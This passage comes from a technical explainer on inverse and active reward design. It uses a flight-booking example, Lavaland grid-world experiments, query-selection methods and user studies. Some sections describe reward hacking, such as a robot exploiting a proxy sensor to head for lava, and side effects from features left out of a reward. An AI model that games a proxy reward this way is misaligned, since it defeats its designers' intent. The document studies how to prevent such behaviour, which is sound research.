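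$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\, P(w), \qquad \tilde Z(w) = \int \exp\left(\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi(\tilde w')\right) d\tilde w'$$

The learner can't leave out Z̃, because it differs from one candidate reward to the next. Without it, the learner would favour any reward that scores the training behaviour highly, even if that reward scores everything else highly too. For example, Alice's program buys a red-eye flight. If we drop Z̃ and keep β = 1, the hypothesis that she would pay 10 dollars extra to fly at night becomes 442,000 times as likely as the true one, compared with only 1.02 times when Z̃ is included.

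Calculating Z̃ takes a lot of computation because the learner has to solve a planning problem for each alternative proxy to work out how the agent would behave under it, and there may be infinitely many proxies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use two approximations.

The first replaces the integral with a sample of weights w₁, w₂ and so on:

$$\hat Z(w) = \exp(\beta\, w \cdot \phi_w) + \sum_{i} \exp(\beta\, w \cdot \phi_i)$$

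The features φᵢ come from the behaviour that is best under wᵢ, so the learner computes them once and reuses them. It then solves one more planning problem for each candidate w to find φ_w. The researchers found that including the φ_w term helped. Hadfield-Menell (2021) suggests in his doctoral thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, that this is because the largest term dominates a sum of exponentials, and no behaviour scores higher under w than the one that is best for w.

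The second approximation adds up over trajectories instead of proxies:

$$\hat P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto \left[\frac{\exp(w \cdot \tilde\phi)}{\int \exp(w \cdot \phi(\xi))\, d\xi}\right]^{\beta} P(w)$$

The expression in brackets is the probability of a demonstration with features φ̃ from a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator whose rationality coefficient is 1. Raising it to the power β, which is larger when the designer is assumed to be more reliable, has the same effect as seeing β such demonstrations. The learner computes how the agent would behave in training under the proxy, treats that behavior as β demonstrations from the designer, and runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

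This approximation is convenient, but it can shift the learner's beliefs even when the proxy provides no evidence. With β = 10, the learner's belief in n = 3 stays at 50 percent under the exact model with Alice's four proxies, but falls to 39 percent under the approximation. Someone who chooses noisily and dislikes night flights would occasionally have bought the daytime flight, so ten imagined purchases of the red-eye look like evidence that Alice doesn't mind flying at night.

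### What a single proxy reveals

If the designer is perfect, a proxy shows only that the behaviour it causes in training is the best available there. For Alice, this gives the same two inequalities as watching her buy the flight herself, s > 1 and n < 1 + s. Every pair of values that satisfies them gives her proxy the same likelihood, so the learner's relative beliefs about those pairs don't change. The proxy therefore doesn't determine the order of the two rejected flights, which depends on whether n is above 2.

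If the designer is imperfect, the proxy can be slightly stronger evidence for one of these rewards than for another, just as a purchase can be when choices are noisy. This difference doesn't depend on what Alice wrote about red-eyes, and it disappears for a feature that never occurs in training, because the feature's weight cancels out.

A literal reading of a proxy ranks all the options in a single order. Ten flights with no ties can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. The literal reading leaves only one of these, whereas knowing only the best flight can leave as many as 362,880. Brown, Ek and Mullins suggest treating a designer's reward as a ranking of trajectories, which has the same problem as the literal reading. If the learner treated Alice's proxy this way, it would infer that she prefers the 6-dollar flight to the 8-dollar one, and therefore that n is below 2.

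Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their approach to pragmatics, the study of how people interpret language in context. If someone says some of the apples are red, we usually conclude that not all are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. The learner likewise considers what else the designer could have written. A red-eye penalty would not have improved the program's behaviour in training, so its absence isn't a sign that Alice doesn't care.

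The model doesn't account for how designers choose training environments. Hadfield-Menell acknowledged in the AXRP interview that designers tend to select ones that bring out what they think is important. If Alice had deliberately tested her program on flights that covered everything she cared about, the learner could infer more from the test set than this model allows.

Even if a written reward reveals no more than behaviour does, one reason to ask for it is that some behaviour is hard to demonstrate. Hadfield-Menell gives the example of a robot arm with seven joints, which nobody can operate by controlling each motor directly. A person can still write a reward and let a planner find the movements. The resulting behaviour is also guaranteed to be the best under some reward, so the learner can always explain it, whereas a clumsy demonstration may not be the best under any reward that the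 learner considers.

### Several training environments

A designer can reveal more by writing separate rewards for different environments. Suppose Alice also tests her program on the two nonstops, with the overnight flight at 10 dollars and the daytime flight at 11. The program buys the overnight flight, but she prefers the daytime one, so she adds a red-eye penalty. Whether she sets the penalty at 2 or 50, the learner infers that n > 1. Combined with the first test, this gives 1 < n < 1 + s. These bounds are enough to choose correctly between the two nonstops, but not to rank the two flights she rejected in the first test.

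To combine the rewards, the learner multiplies their likelihoods:

$$P(w \mid \tilde w^{(1)}, \dots, \tilde w^{(N)}) \propto P(w) \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde w^{(i)} \mid w, \tilde M^{(i)})$$

Hadfield-Menell's thesis reports tests of this method with people. In the first, 30 participants saw the route a robot should take in each of five grid-worlds, and adjusted sliders until it took that route. They did this once with a separate reward for each grid and once with a single reward for all five. The separate rewards took less time and led to lower regret on 100 new grids. Participants also rated them much easier to design, averaging 5.49 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.35 for the single reward. Applying inverse reward design to the single reward lowered its regret, but not to the level of the separate rewards. A second study, with 60 participants and a simulated robot arm, had similar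 results.

A third study, with 80 participants, examined how much the choice of environments mattered. Regret was lower when fewer rewards could produce the desired route, as we would expect if such environments rule out more candidates. But participants spent longer on those environments.

These studies are good evidence that people find it easier to write a reward for one environment at a time, but weaker evidence about preferences people forget to include. The researchers chose the true reward and showed participants the correct route, so participants didn't have to work out what they wanted or remember to include it.

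### Planning for the worst case

A learner that maximises expected reward acts on the average value of each uncertain weight, so uncertainty alone doesn't make it careful. If it has never encountered lava and its prior for the weight on lava averages zero, it may drive straight through.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the learner risk-averse instead. It draws a sample of weights from its posterior and looks for the trajectory with the best worst case:

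$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\, \min_{i}\; \left(w_i \cdot \phi(\xi) - c_i\right)$$

The constants cᵢ are needed because choices reveal only differences in reward, so each sampled reward has an arbitrary zero point. The zero point doesn't matter when the learner maximises expected reward, but it can change the worst case.

Suppose the learner thinks n is either 0 or 3 and compares the two nonstops without any correction. With a penalty of n for flying at night, the overnight flight is worth −10 or −13, and the daytime flight is worth −11 either way. The daytime flight has the better worst case, so the learner buys it. If the programmer instead records the same preference as a bonus of n for flying by day, the overnight flight is worth −10 either way and the daytime flight is worth −11 or −8. The learner then buys the overnight flight, even though its beliefs about Alice are the same in both cases.

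Hadfield-Menell said in the interview that his first attempt at risk-averse planning failed completely for this reason, and that it took him a long time to find out why. The solution is to choose a reference point to which every sampled reward gives the same value. The researchers tried three:

- the starting state, which makes the robot tend to stay where it is when it is very uncertain;
- the average features from training, which make it fall back on behaviour like that in training;
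- the other trajectories available, so that the robot looks for one that compares well with them under every sampled reward.

The second worked best in the tests, probably because the test environments resembled the training ones. The designer still has to decide how the robot should act when it is uncertain, because the posterior doesn't determine that.

The researchers also tried taking the worst case separately at each step, so that a different sampled reward could apply to each patch of ground. This was more cautious and much more reliable. They think this is because the learner needs only one sample in which lava is terrible, whereas taking the worst case over the whole trajectory requires a single sample that captures the worst case for every type of terrain.

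This caution also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that would be good, such as a giant pot of gold. When the interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked why the robot shouldn't maximise expected utility, Hadfield-Menell accepted that the unknown terrain could be a magic carpet that takes the robot straight to its goal. To the robot, this is as plausible as lava. He defended risk aversion as a rough way to account for possible catastrophe without specifying a detailed prior. But as Filan pointed out, extreme outcomes justify caution only if the bad ones are more likely or more extreme than the good ones. That may well be true of most surprises a robot meets, but it is an assumption about the world and doesn't come from the proxy.

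### Lavaland

The researchers tested the whole method in Lavaland, a grid-world where a robot moves in four directions and should reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The training map is 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass. The test maps are 66.5 percent dirt, 28.5 percent grass and 5 percent lava, which the designer didn't foresee. They measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava, and compared it with the share for a robot that optimised the proxy literally.

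In two simple conditions, the robot could observe the terrain type directly. The first tested for side effects, meaning harm from something the designer left out. The robot had a feature for lava, but no lava appeared in training, so any weight on that feature fitted the proxy equally well.

The second experiment tested for reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score in a way that the designer didn't intend. The robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, and the proxy reward used only one of them. In the test, lava looked like the target to that sensor and like grass to the other. A robot that takes the proxy literally may head for the lava if it is closer than the real target. A robot using inverse reward design also considers rewards based on the other sensor, which would have worked just as well in training, so it goes to the target that both sensors recognise.

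In both conditions, inverse reward design reduced the share of runs that entered lava. Lava covered only 5 percent of the map, so the robot could usually find a way around it.

Two harder conditions removed the terrain labels. Instead, each type of terrain produced 50 noisy measurements, none of them designed to detect lava. The designer wanted to give +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. They could either fit a linear reward to the raw measurements, using 1,000 examples of the familiar terrain, or train a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target and attach the rewards to the labels.

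With raw measurements, the results were similar to those in the simple conditions. The robot using inverse reward design avoided lava without having any concept of it, because rewards that penalised lava's unusual measurements were as likely as the one the designer wrote. With the classifier, both methods did considerably worse. The classifier often mistook at least one lava cell on the literal robot's map for a target. Inverse reward design did worse because the classifier's labels were not a linear function of the measurements, so a linear reward could not easily explain the training behaviour.

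These results show that the inference can work, but the test favours it in several ways. The researchers scored the robot only on avoiding lava, so one that never moved would have had a perfect score. They also chose their planning method by comparing six versions on the two simple conditions before the main experiment. No person designed any of the rewards, and in the simple conditions the researchers picked the proxy at random.

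The method also depends on the learner considering a reward close to the true one. The researchers note that if the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue values, probably no linear reward would represent what the designer wants. They also assume that designers' errors are unsystematic, but real designers may tend to forget the same kinds of things.

### Rewards written by models, and repairs

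Some recent systems have a model write the reward. *RDA* (2026), which describes a system called Reward Design Agent, restates the reward design problem with an instruction I in place of the true reward:

$$R^\star \in \arg\max_{R}\; S(L(E, R), I)$$

L trains a policy in environment E with reward R, and S scores how well the policy's behaviour matches the instruction. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which uses IRD to mean iterative rather than inverse reward design, compares ways of doing this. One system, Eureka, keeps the reward whose policy has the highest success rate, while Reward Design Agent uses a vision-language model to assess images of the policy's behaviour.

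These systems search for a reward that works, which is reward design rather than its inverse. But they fit the assumption behind inverse reward design unusually well, because they select rewards by the behaviour those rewards produce in training. A reward chosen this way may therefore be as unreliable as Alice's about anything that training didn't test, and a learner could interpret it the same way.

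*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also treats the true reward as unknown, but assumes that, given the true reward, the designer's choice of proxy doesn't depend on the real environment. This is reasonable if designers write rewards without seeing where the agent will act, but less so if they keep adjusting the reward until the agent behaves well in a realistic test, because their errors will then be concentrated in whatever the test left out.

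*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) infers a posterior over rewards for a language model from the model's answers rather than from a written reward. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula to compare an expert model's answers with a baseline's, then checks whether the posterior is reliable enough to use.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses comparisons to correct a proxy reward that a person wrote. Its method trains a policy on the proxy, and the person then compares that policy's trajectories with those of a reference policy. The method changes the reward only for steps that the proxy scored too high, on the idea that a few targeted corrections may be enough.

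For Alice, this could mean comparing the overnight nonstop her program chose with the daytime one, and adding the missing penalty if she prefers the daytime flight. The method relies more on her proxy reward than inverse reward design does, because it changes that reward only where someone has found a fault. She doesn't have to answer questions about weights she got right, but the program has to propose a bad flight before she can correct the reward.

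## Asking designers to compare imperfect reward functions

Alice's proxy reward didn't show how she compares the two flights she rejected, because she could write any reward and chose one that bought the best flight. Mindermann and colleagues proposed active inverse reward design, which limits the designer's options. The learner offers her a small set of proxy rewards, called a query, and she picks the one that leads to the best behaviour in the training environment. If none of them leads to optimal behaviour, she has to compare suboptimal behaviours.

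For Alice, the query could contain two proxies that both give stops a weight of zero. The table shows how each one scores the flights.

| Proxy reward | 7 dollars, nonstop, overnight | 8 dollars, one stop, daytime | 6 dollars, one stop, overnight | Flight the program buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minus the price | −7 | −8 | −6 | 6 dollars |
| Minus the price, minus 3 for a red-eye | −10 | −8 | −9 | 8 dollars |

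Both proxies are wrong, since Alice does care about stops, and neither leads to the nonstop flight. She prefers the 8-dollar flight to the 6-dollar one, so she picks the second proxy. If she chooses perfectly, the learner can conclude that n, the amount she would pay to avoid a night flight, is above 2 dollars. It can't conclude that n is 3, because a proxy with a red-eye penalty of 9 would have led to the same flight.

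If she chooses noisily, her choice gives as much information as a direct comparison of those two flights. Suppose β = 1 and the learner is given how much she dislikes a stop but assigns equal probability to n = 3 and n = 0. The expected information gain is then 0.30 bits, compared with 0.009 bits when she could choose from four proxies that included the correct reward.

### The counting argument

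Mindermann and colleagues explain the advantage of pairwise comparisons by counting possible outcomes. Suppose there are N proxies, each leading to a different behaviour, and the designer never makes mistakes. If she picks the best of all N, there are N possible outcomes, and asking her again produces the same answer. If she compares them two at a time, the learner can eventually recover her full ranking, which has N! possible outcomes. For five proxies, that is 120 outcomes instead of 5.

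Collecting the extra information takes more questions. A two-way comparison provides at most one bit, so sorting five proxies can take seven comparisons. Restricting the choice helps because the learner can keep selecting questions about what is still uncertain.

N! is also only an upper limit on the number of possible orders. Proxies that lead to the same behaviour are tied, and a linear reward rules out many orders. With only two features, for example, ten behaviours can appear in at most 90 orders, compared with the 3.6 million that the formula allows. This is because the order changes only when a pair of behaviours swaps places, and each of the 45 pairs swaps twice as the direction of the weights turns through a full circle. A learner that assumes a linear reward therefore has far fewer orders to distinguish.

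### How the learner chooses a query

The learner starts with a large set of candidates for the true reward and believes in each of them equally. It then repeats three steps:

1. It builds the query with the highest expected information gain.
2. The designer picks a proxy from the query.
3. The learner updates its beliefs using the likelihood from inverse reward design, with the query as the choice set.

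The third step takes much less computation than in ordinary inverse reward design, because the normalising constant sums over the few proxies in the query instead of every proxy the designer could have written.

The expected gain is again the learner's uncertainty about her answer, minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew her true reward. The subtraction matters here because different proxies can lead to the same behaviour. Suppose both proxies penalise stops and only one penalises red-eyes, but an agent optimising either one would buy the nonstop. The learner has 1 bit of uncertainty about which proxy she will pick, and would still have 1 bit if it knew her true reward, so the expected gain is zero.

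Volume removal, a popular alternative criterion, fails in this case. It scores a question by how much probability the learner expects the answer to remove, before the learner rescales its beliefs to add up to 1. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (*Asking Easy Questions*, 2019) proved that a question with identical options gets the highest possible score under this criterion. Researchers still got good results with volume removal because their search methods usually stopped at some other question.

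Finding the best query exactly would take too long because there are about 75 million ways to choose five proxies from a pool of 100. The algorithm instead starts with one random proxy and repeatedly adds the one that increases the gain most, which takes at most about 500 evaluations.

The pool is a random sample of possible proxies. Many proxies lead to the same behaviour, a degeneracy that makes inverse reinforcement learning difficult but is useful here because a small sample can still cover most behaviours. The learner computes the behaviour each proxy in the pool leads to before it asks anything, so it doesn't need to plan while the designer waits. The pool doesn't have to contain the true reward, because the learner keeps its candidates for the true reward separately.

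### Setting a few weights at a time

Two proxies that differ on many features can be hard to compare, since each may be better in some respects. Mindermann and colleagues therefore designed a second type of question, the feature query. The learner fixes most of the weights, and the designer sets the rest, perhaps by moving sliders and watching how the behaviour changes.

How much the learner can infer depends on the values of the fixed weights. Suppose Alice sets the red-eye penalty while the learner fixes the penalty for a stop at 0. The program buys the 6-dollar flight if the red-eye penalty is below 2 and the 8-dollar flight if it is above 2. Alice chooses a value above 2, so the learner can infer that n is above 2. If the learner instead fixes the stop penalty at 5, the program buys the nonstop for any red-eye penalty below 6. Alice chooses a value in that range, and the learner finds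 out only that she likes the nonstop best.

The algorithm chooses the free features greedily, one at a time, as it does proxies. It then adjusts the fixed weights by gradient descent, using a differentiable planner. To estimate the gain, it allows nine values for a single free weight, five each for two weights, or three each for three. A query with three free weights therefore covers 27 proxies. Even the slowest settings took only a few seconds per query on one graphics processor.

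### Experiments with simulated designers

The researchers tested the method on two tasks. In the first, a program chose from 100 flights, each with 20 randomly generated features. In the second, a robot moved for 20 steps around a 10-by-10 grid with walls and 20 objects. It had to approach "hot" objects and avoid "cold" ones, and the features were its distances from the objects.

A simulated designer answered 20 queries about a single training environment. After each answer, the learner used its average estimate of the reward to plan in 100 new environments, and the researchers measured its regret. In most experiments, the learner considered a million candidate rewards.

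The first experiment compared randomly chosen queries of different sizes with full inverse reward design, in which the designer picks from every possible proxy. The researchers used only 10,000 candidates to keep the full version feasible. Larger queries did better on the first question, but after about five questions, small queries led to lower regret than the full version. By then the learner had mostly found the best behaviour in the training environment, so asking for it again revealed little. The test also had the designer answer the full version 20 times, although a designer would normally write a reward only once.

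Choosing queries actively helped further. With five proxies per query, the greedy method had much lower regret than random selection and matched a search that tried 10,000 random queries each time. Its advantage over random selection grew as the learner's uncertainty shrank, because few random queries targeted the uncertainty that remained. For feature queries, optimising both the free features and the fixed weights worked best, but optimising only the free features also worked well.

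The method could also learn a reward that none of the proxies could express. In this experiment, the true reward included hundreds of interactions between features, while every proxy was linear. This works because the learner uses only the behaviour each proxy causes. Suppose Alice dislikes stops more at night than during the day. A linear proxy can't represent that preference, but it can still select flights for her to compare, and her answers will reflect what she thinks of them.

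Feature queries led to lower regret in this test than random queries or full inverse reward design. But the learner has to allow for the interactions. When it assumed the true reward was linear, it became confident in a wrong answer, with low entropy and high regret.

Larger queries also reduced the total regret over all 20 questions. Mindermann and colleagues suggest that a learner could start with large queries and move to smaller ones. They acknowledge that their simulated designer answered large queries as accurately as small ones, which is unrealistic.

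The simulated designer was also quite reliable. Its β was 0.5, but the weights ranged from −9 to 9, so the differences in reward were usually large. Between two randomly chosen flights, it would pick the worse one only about 3 percent of the time. The learner also knew the correct β. The results therefore show that the questions are informative, but not whether people can answer them.

### Why not compare trajectories directly?

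If only the behaviour matters, the learner could show the designer two trajectories and leave out the rewards. For a choice between two proxies, the evidence would be the same, as it was for Alice's two flights. Mindermann and colleagues agree that their method is excessive for a one-step problem like hers, but they give four reasons to use rewards in longer tasks:

- There are usually far fewer rewards to search through. A robot that takes 20 steps in four possible directions has about a trillion action sequences, but its reward may have only 20 weights.
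- A feature query can cover hundreds of rewards without overwhelming the designer.
- A designer who understands the features can set weights directly.
- Each trajectory is the best one under some reward, so it should make more sense to a person than a random trajectory would.

The first and last advantages don't require showing anyone a reward. A learner can search through rewards to generate trajectories, then ask only about the trajectories. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) did this for driving in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*. They prepared 7,000 queries from 19 reward functions and 40 traffic situations, and wrote that their users were "essentially comparing reward functions".

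*CRED* (Tung, Kumar et al., 2026) tested a more active version with people. Its algorithm samples a varied set of weights from its posterior, plans the best trajectory for each, and presents the pair with the highest information gain for comparison. It also searches for an environment in which such a pair would be especially informative.

Twenty-five participants used this method and two alternatives to teach a robot arm not to carry coffee over electronics, and a delivery robot to avoid asphalt roads. They answered six queries per task. One alternative used random trajectories in random environments, and the other based its trajectories on the learner's current best guess. The table gives median results.

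| Measure | CRED | Random trajectories | Current best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the true reward, coffee | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Correlation with the true reward, delivery | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Ease of choosing (out of 7) | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Mental workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

These results support the claim that people find purposeful trajectories easier to compare, although the random ones were at a disadvantage because they didn't have to reach the goal. On the coffee task, CRED and random trajectories did not differ significantly in accuracy. Since CRED's users saw only trajectories, the case for showing people rewards depends mainly on feature queries, which have no obvious equivalent for trajectories.

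### Can people answer these questions?

A comparison can be hard because the two options are almost equally good. Choosing questions by information gain tends to avoid such comparisons. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot that is learning how fast to move and could ask whether someone prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. Either answer would rule out half of the possible speeds, but the person probably can't tell the two apart.

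A comparison can also be hard because the options differ in many ways. The Boltzmann-rational model doesn't account for this, since it predicts errors only from the difference in reward. Alice might struggle to weigh a cheap overnight flight with two stops against an expensive daytime one, even if one is much better for her. In that case, the model would predict that she rarely chooses the worse flight.

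A pilot study by Basu and colleagues, with only a few participants, suggests that this second difficulty matters. They asked people which of two drives they preferred and, in one version, which feature was most responsible. The estimated β for the comparisons was 5.65 when they asked about features and 1.6 when they didn't. For two drives whose rewards differ by 0.5, this means people would choose the better one 94 percent of the time instead of 69 percent. The algorithm that asked about features selected drives that differed on very few features, which may explain the improvement. The extra question may also have made people think more carefully.

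Designers do much worse when they judge reward functions without seeing the behaviour each one causes. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, gave 11 reinforcement learning practitioners pairs of written reward functions for a simple game about eating and drinking. The participants saw an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories and chose the function that they thought fitted the expert's preferences better. They picked the one that trained a better agent only 65 percent of the time, and 55 percent of the participants did no better than chance.

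Their success rate rose to between 93 and 95 percent when they also saw a score for how well each function's ranking agreed with the expert's. If there are no ties, this score is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Choosing with the score requires little more than picking the larger number, so the improvement is stronger evidence about the score than about how well people understand rewards.

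Setting many weights at once is difficult too. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), another 11 practitioners adjusted eight weights for landing a simulated spacecraft. They could see which of two clips an expert preferred in each of 15 pairs, and how their own reward scored those clips. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 20 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent when participants also saw the agreement score. Participants made an average of 50 adjustments without the score and 44 with it.

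A feature query should be easier, because the designer sets only a few weights and can see the resulting behaviour. The slider studies in Hadfield-Menell's thesis offer some support for this, since people did better with a separate reward for each environment. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) reports a follow-up with five types of terrain. The advantage was clearest when each environment contained three or four types. It mostly disappeared when every environment contained all five, because participants then had to consider every weight each time.

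In most of these studies, the researchers told participants what to want or showed them an expert's preferences. This makes accuracy easy to measure, but it leaves out the work of deciding between two options people would never normally choose, which may be the hardest part of answering a query about suboptimal behaviour.

### Asking about new environments

Restricting the proxies doesn't help with a feature that never appears in training, because its weight still has no effect on behaviour there. Mindermann and colleagues suggested that the learner could solve this by designing new environments, and two later methods add environments in different ways.

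In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), the learner proposes an environment and the designer then writes a proxy reward for it. For example, the learner could make the 7-dollar nonstop unavailable. Alice would then write a reward that buys the 8-dollar flight, which shows that n is above 2 without limiting which proxies she can write. The learner could also add a kind of flight that she hadn't considered.

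The algorithm samples 64 possible environments and proposes the one with the highest expected information gain. To simplify the calculation, it assumes that the designer will respond with exactly the true reward. Each proposal took about four minutes. The designer can write a reward for the new environment alone or revise one that has to work in all the environments so far. If she adds a feature, the learner uses her earlier proxies to infer all the weights again.

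He and Dragan tested this on a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane while avoiding two other cars and two traffic cones. With simulated designers, their method led to lower regret than proposing random environments or those with the closest obstacles. It also tended to find environments where the current reward failed. One of these looked easy, with just two other cars on the road, but the car crashed.

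They then asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design rewards for the driving behaviour they preferred. There was no known true reward, so the researchers counted violations of seven rules, such as colliding or leaving the road. The experts' rewards led to the fewest violations when the learner chose environments by information gain. Some of the proposed environments revealed problems that the rules did not cover, such as a car that narrowly avoided a collision. This is useful evidence from people with their own preferences, but it tests the choice of environments rather than comparisons between rewards, since the experts could write any reward they liked.

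The method needs a simulator and a good range of possible environments. If the robot later encounters something the simulator can't produce, the designer will have had no chance to respond to it.

*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) keeps the restricted queries but asks each one in several environments. The learner collects the environments it encounters into a batch and chooses a query of five proxies. The designer picks the best proxy for each environment. The same five proxies can lead to different behaviours in different environments, so a single query produces several different comparisons.

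Liampas tested this on a 12-by-12 grid with simulated answers. With only one environment, the learner came close to the best performance after about 50 queries but never found the exact reward. With batches, it did find the exact reward:

| Environments per batch | Queries per batch | Queries needed | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 30 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 15 |
| 10 | 3 | 1 | 10 |

The learner needed the fewest answers when it spread them over many environments. Both versions selected queries the same way, so the comparison with a single environment is fair in that respect, but Liampas lacked the resources to run the better selection methods from the original paper. A designer also has to give many more answers than there are queries. When Liampas used one answer for a whole batch, the learner's beliefs never converged on a single reward.

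In another test, each new batch introduced features absent from earlier ones. The learner reached the best performance after about 40 answers, so it could learn the new weights without starting again. Until then, though, it may have to act in environments with features whose weights it hasn't learned.

Liampas therefore added a cautious planner, which samples rewards from the posterior and avoids states where the samples disagree. The best version subtracted the variance of the sampled rewards from their average. It chose more predictable routes than an ordinary planner but earned much less true reward while the learner was uncertain. Sometimes it stayed near the start instead of heading for the goal. The loss shrank only when the learner was almost sure of the true reward, and by then the ordinary planner performed optimally too.

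## How much one answer tells

People have limited patience for questions, so it matters how much a learner gets from each answer. Alice could buy a flight, compare two, rank five or write a reward function. Jeon and colleagues make these answers comparable by treating each as a "reward-rational choice", meaning an approximately rational choice from a set of options the person may never have seen listed.

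### Constraints on the weights

The model needs a choice set C and a grounding function ψ, which maps each option to a trajectory or to a probability distribution over trajectories. The person chooses c* with probability

$$P(c^* \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c^*)}[r(\xi)]\right)}{\sum_{c \in C} \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c)}[r(\xi)]\right)}$$

If Alice compares two flights, the options are already trajectories, so ψ leaves them unchanged. If she writes a proxy reward, ψ maps each reward she could have written to the flight her program would buy. The model also covers behaviour that doesn't look like a choice. When someone switches off a moving robot, the choice set is "off" and "do nothing". ψ maps "off" to the robot stopping where it is and "do nothing" to the path it was about to take, and the learner can infer that the person prefers the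 robot to stop.

If people choose perfectly and the reward is linear, every answer becomes a set of inequalities on the weights:

| Answer | Choice set | Inequalities |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Two trajectories | 1 |
| Best of K | K trajectories | K − 1, each between the winner and a loser |
| Full ranking of K | Whatever remains at each pick | K − 1 between neighbours, which imply the rest |
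| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have produced | One for each alternative |
| Proxy reward | Every reward the designer could have written | One for each other behaviour those rewards cause |

Ranking a above b means that w · (φ(a) − φ(b)) ≥ 0. The weights that satisfy this form a half-space, so one comparison rules out half the possible directions of w. A demonstration imposes many such constraints at once. In the grid-world where a robot takes 20 steps, a perfect demonstration is at least as good as each of about a trillion alternatives.

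Most of these inequalities are redundant, though, so their number can be misleading. With only two weights, the region that satisfies a trillion inequalities is still a wedge with at most two edges. A best-of-K answer and a full ranking can each be written as K − 1 inequalities, but the two sets aren't equally useful. Alice's purchase and her full ranking each gave two inequalities on s and n, the amounts she would pay to avoid a stop and a night, but only the ranking set a lower limit on n.

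What can be inferred from an answer also depends on how the options differ. In Jeon and colleagues' illustration, a robot has to reach a goal without crossing a rug. The person compares two routes that both end at the goal, so their answer shows that they dislike crossing the rug but not that they want the robot to reach the goal. A demonstration shows both, since the person could have ended it elsewhere.

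Different kinds of answer can also complement each other. The same paper describes a robot arm that must trade off efficiency against its distance from a person and a table, with 1,371 candidate rewards. A designer's proxy reward worked in two training environments but left many candidates that behaved badly in two others. The designer then improved one trajectory and compared two more. Every remaining candidate produced the right behaviour in all four environments. This was a worked example with chosen questions, so it doesn't show how often three answers would be enough.

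### Ceilings in bits

An answer with K possible values can carry at most log₂ K bits. Mindermann and colleagues' count of N outcomes against N! therefore gives a ceiling of log₂ K for naming the best of K options and log₂ K! for ranking them all:

| Options | Best | Full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 21.8 |

The robot's 20-step demonstration can give the learner at most 40 bits. A proxy can give at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of different behaviours that the available proxies can cause. If a designer sets 50 weights to three decimal places, but those weights could produce only four behaviours in training, the learner gets at most 2 bits under this model.

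Answers reach these ceilings only if the person makes no mistakes and the learner considers every answer equally likely. When s and n could each be anything from 0 to 10 dollars, Alice's purchase left 58 percent of the pairs possible and her ranking left 40 percent. The purchase therefore gave 0.8 bits of information and the ranking 1.3, about half the ceiling in each case.

Noise can reduce the gain much further. Suppose β = 1, the learner knows that s = 5, and it considers n = 3 and n = 0 equally likely. It expects to gain 0.02 bits from watching Alice buy one of the three flights and 0.31 bits from a full ranking. It expects to gain 0.30 bits from a comparison of just the two flights she would reject, so nearly all the value of the ranking comes from its last two places.

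A pairwise answer can convey more than 1 bit if the person also says how strong the preference is. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) replaces the choice between two trajectories with a slider. A slider with 11 distinguishable positions could convey at most about 3.5 bits, although people may not place it that precisely.

### Precision under Plackett-Luce

The gain in bits depends on what the learner already believes. Fisher information instead measures how sharply the probability of an answer changes when the rewards change. With many independent answers, the variance of a good estimate is about 1 divided by the total Fisher information, so an answer with twice the Fisher information improves the estimate about as much as two of the others.

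We assume that K options have equal rewards and that β = 1. To measure information about reward differences, we add tuᵢ to the reward of option i, where t is small, the numbers u₁ to u_K add up to 0, and their squares add up to 1. Requiring the numbers to add up to 0 excludes changes that raise every reward equally, which don't affect choices.

When someone picks option c from a set S, the derivative of the log-probability at t = 0 is u_c minus the average of u over S. Fisher information is the expected square of this derivative. With equal rewards, it is just the variance of u within S, so for the best of K it is

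$$I_{\text{best}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} u_i^2 = \frac{1}{K}$$

A full ranking consists of picks from K options, then K − 1, and so on. Since every order is equally likely, the m options left at any point are a random subset, and the average variance of u within such a subset is (1 − 1/m)/(K − 1). Adding up the picks gives

$$I_{\text{ranking}} = \sum_{m=2}^{K} \frac{1 - 1/m}{K-1} = \frac{K - H_K}{K-1}, \qquad H_K = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{K}$$

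Comparing one random pair out of the K gives the m = 2 term, 1/(2(K − 1)). None of these results depends on which differences u describes.

| Options | One random pair | Best of K | Full ranking | Ranking, measured in random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 14.1 |

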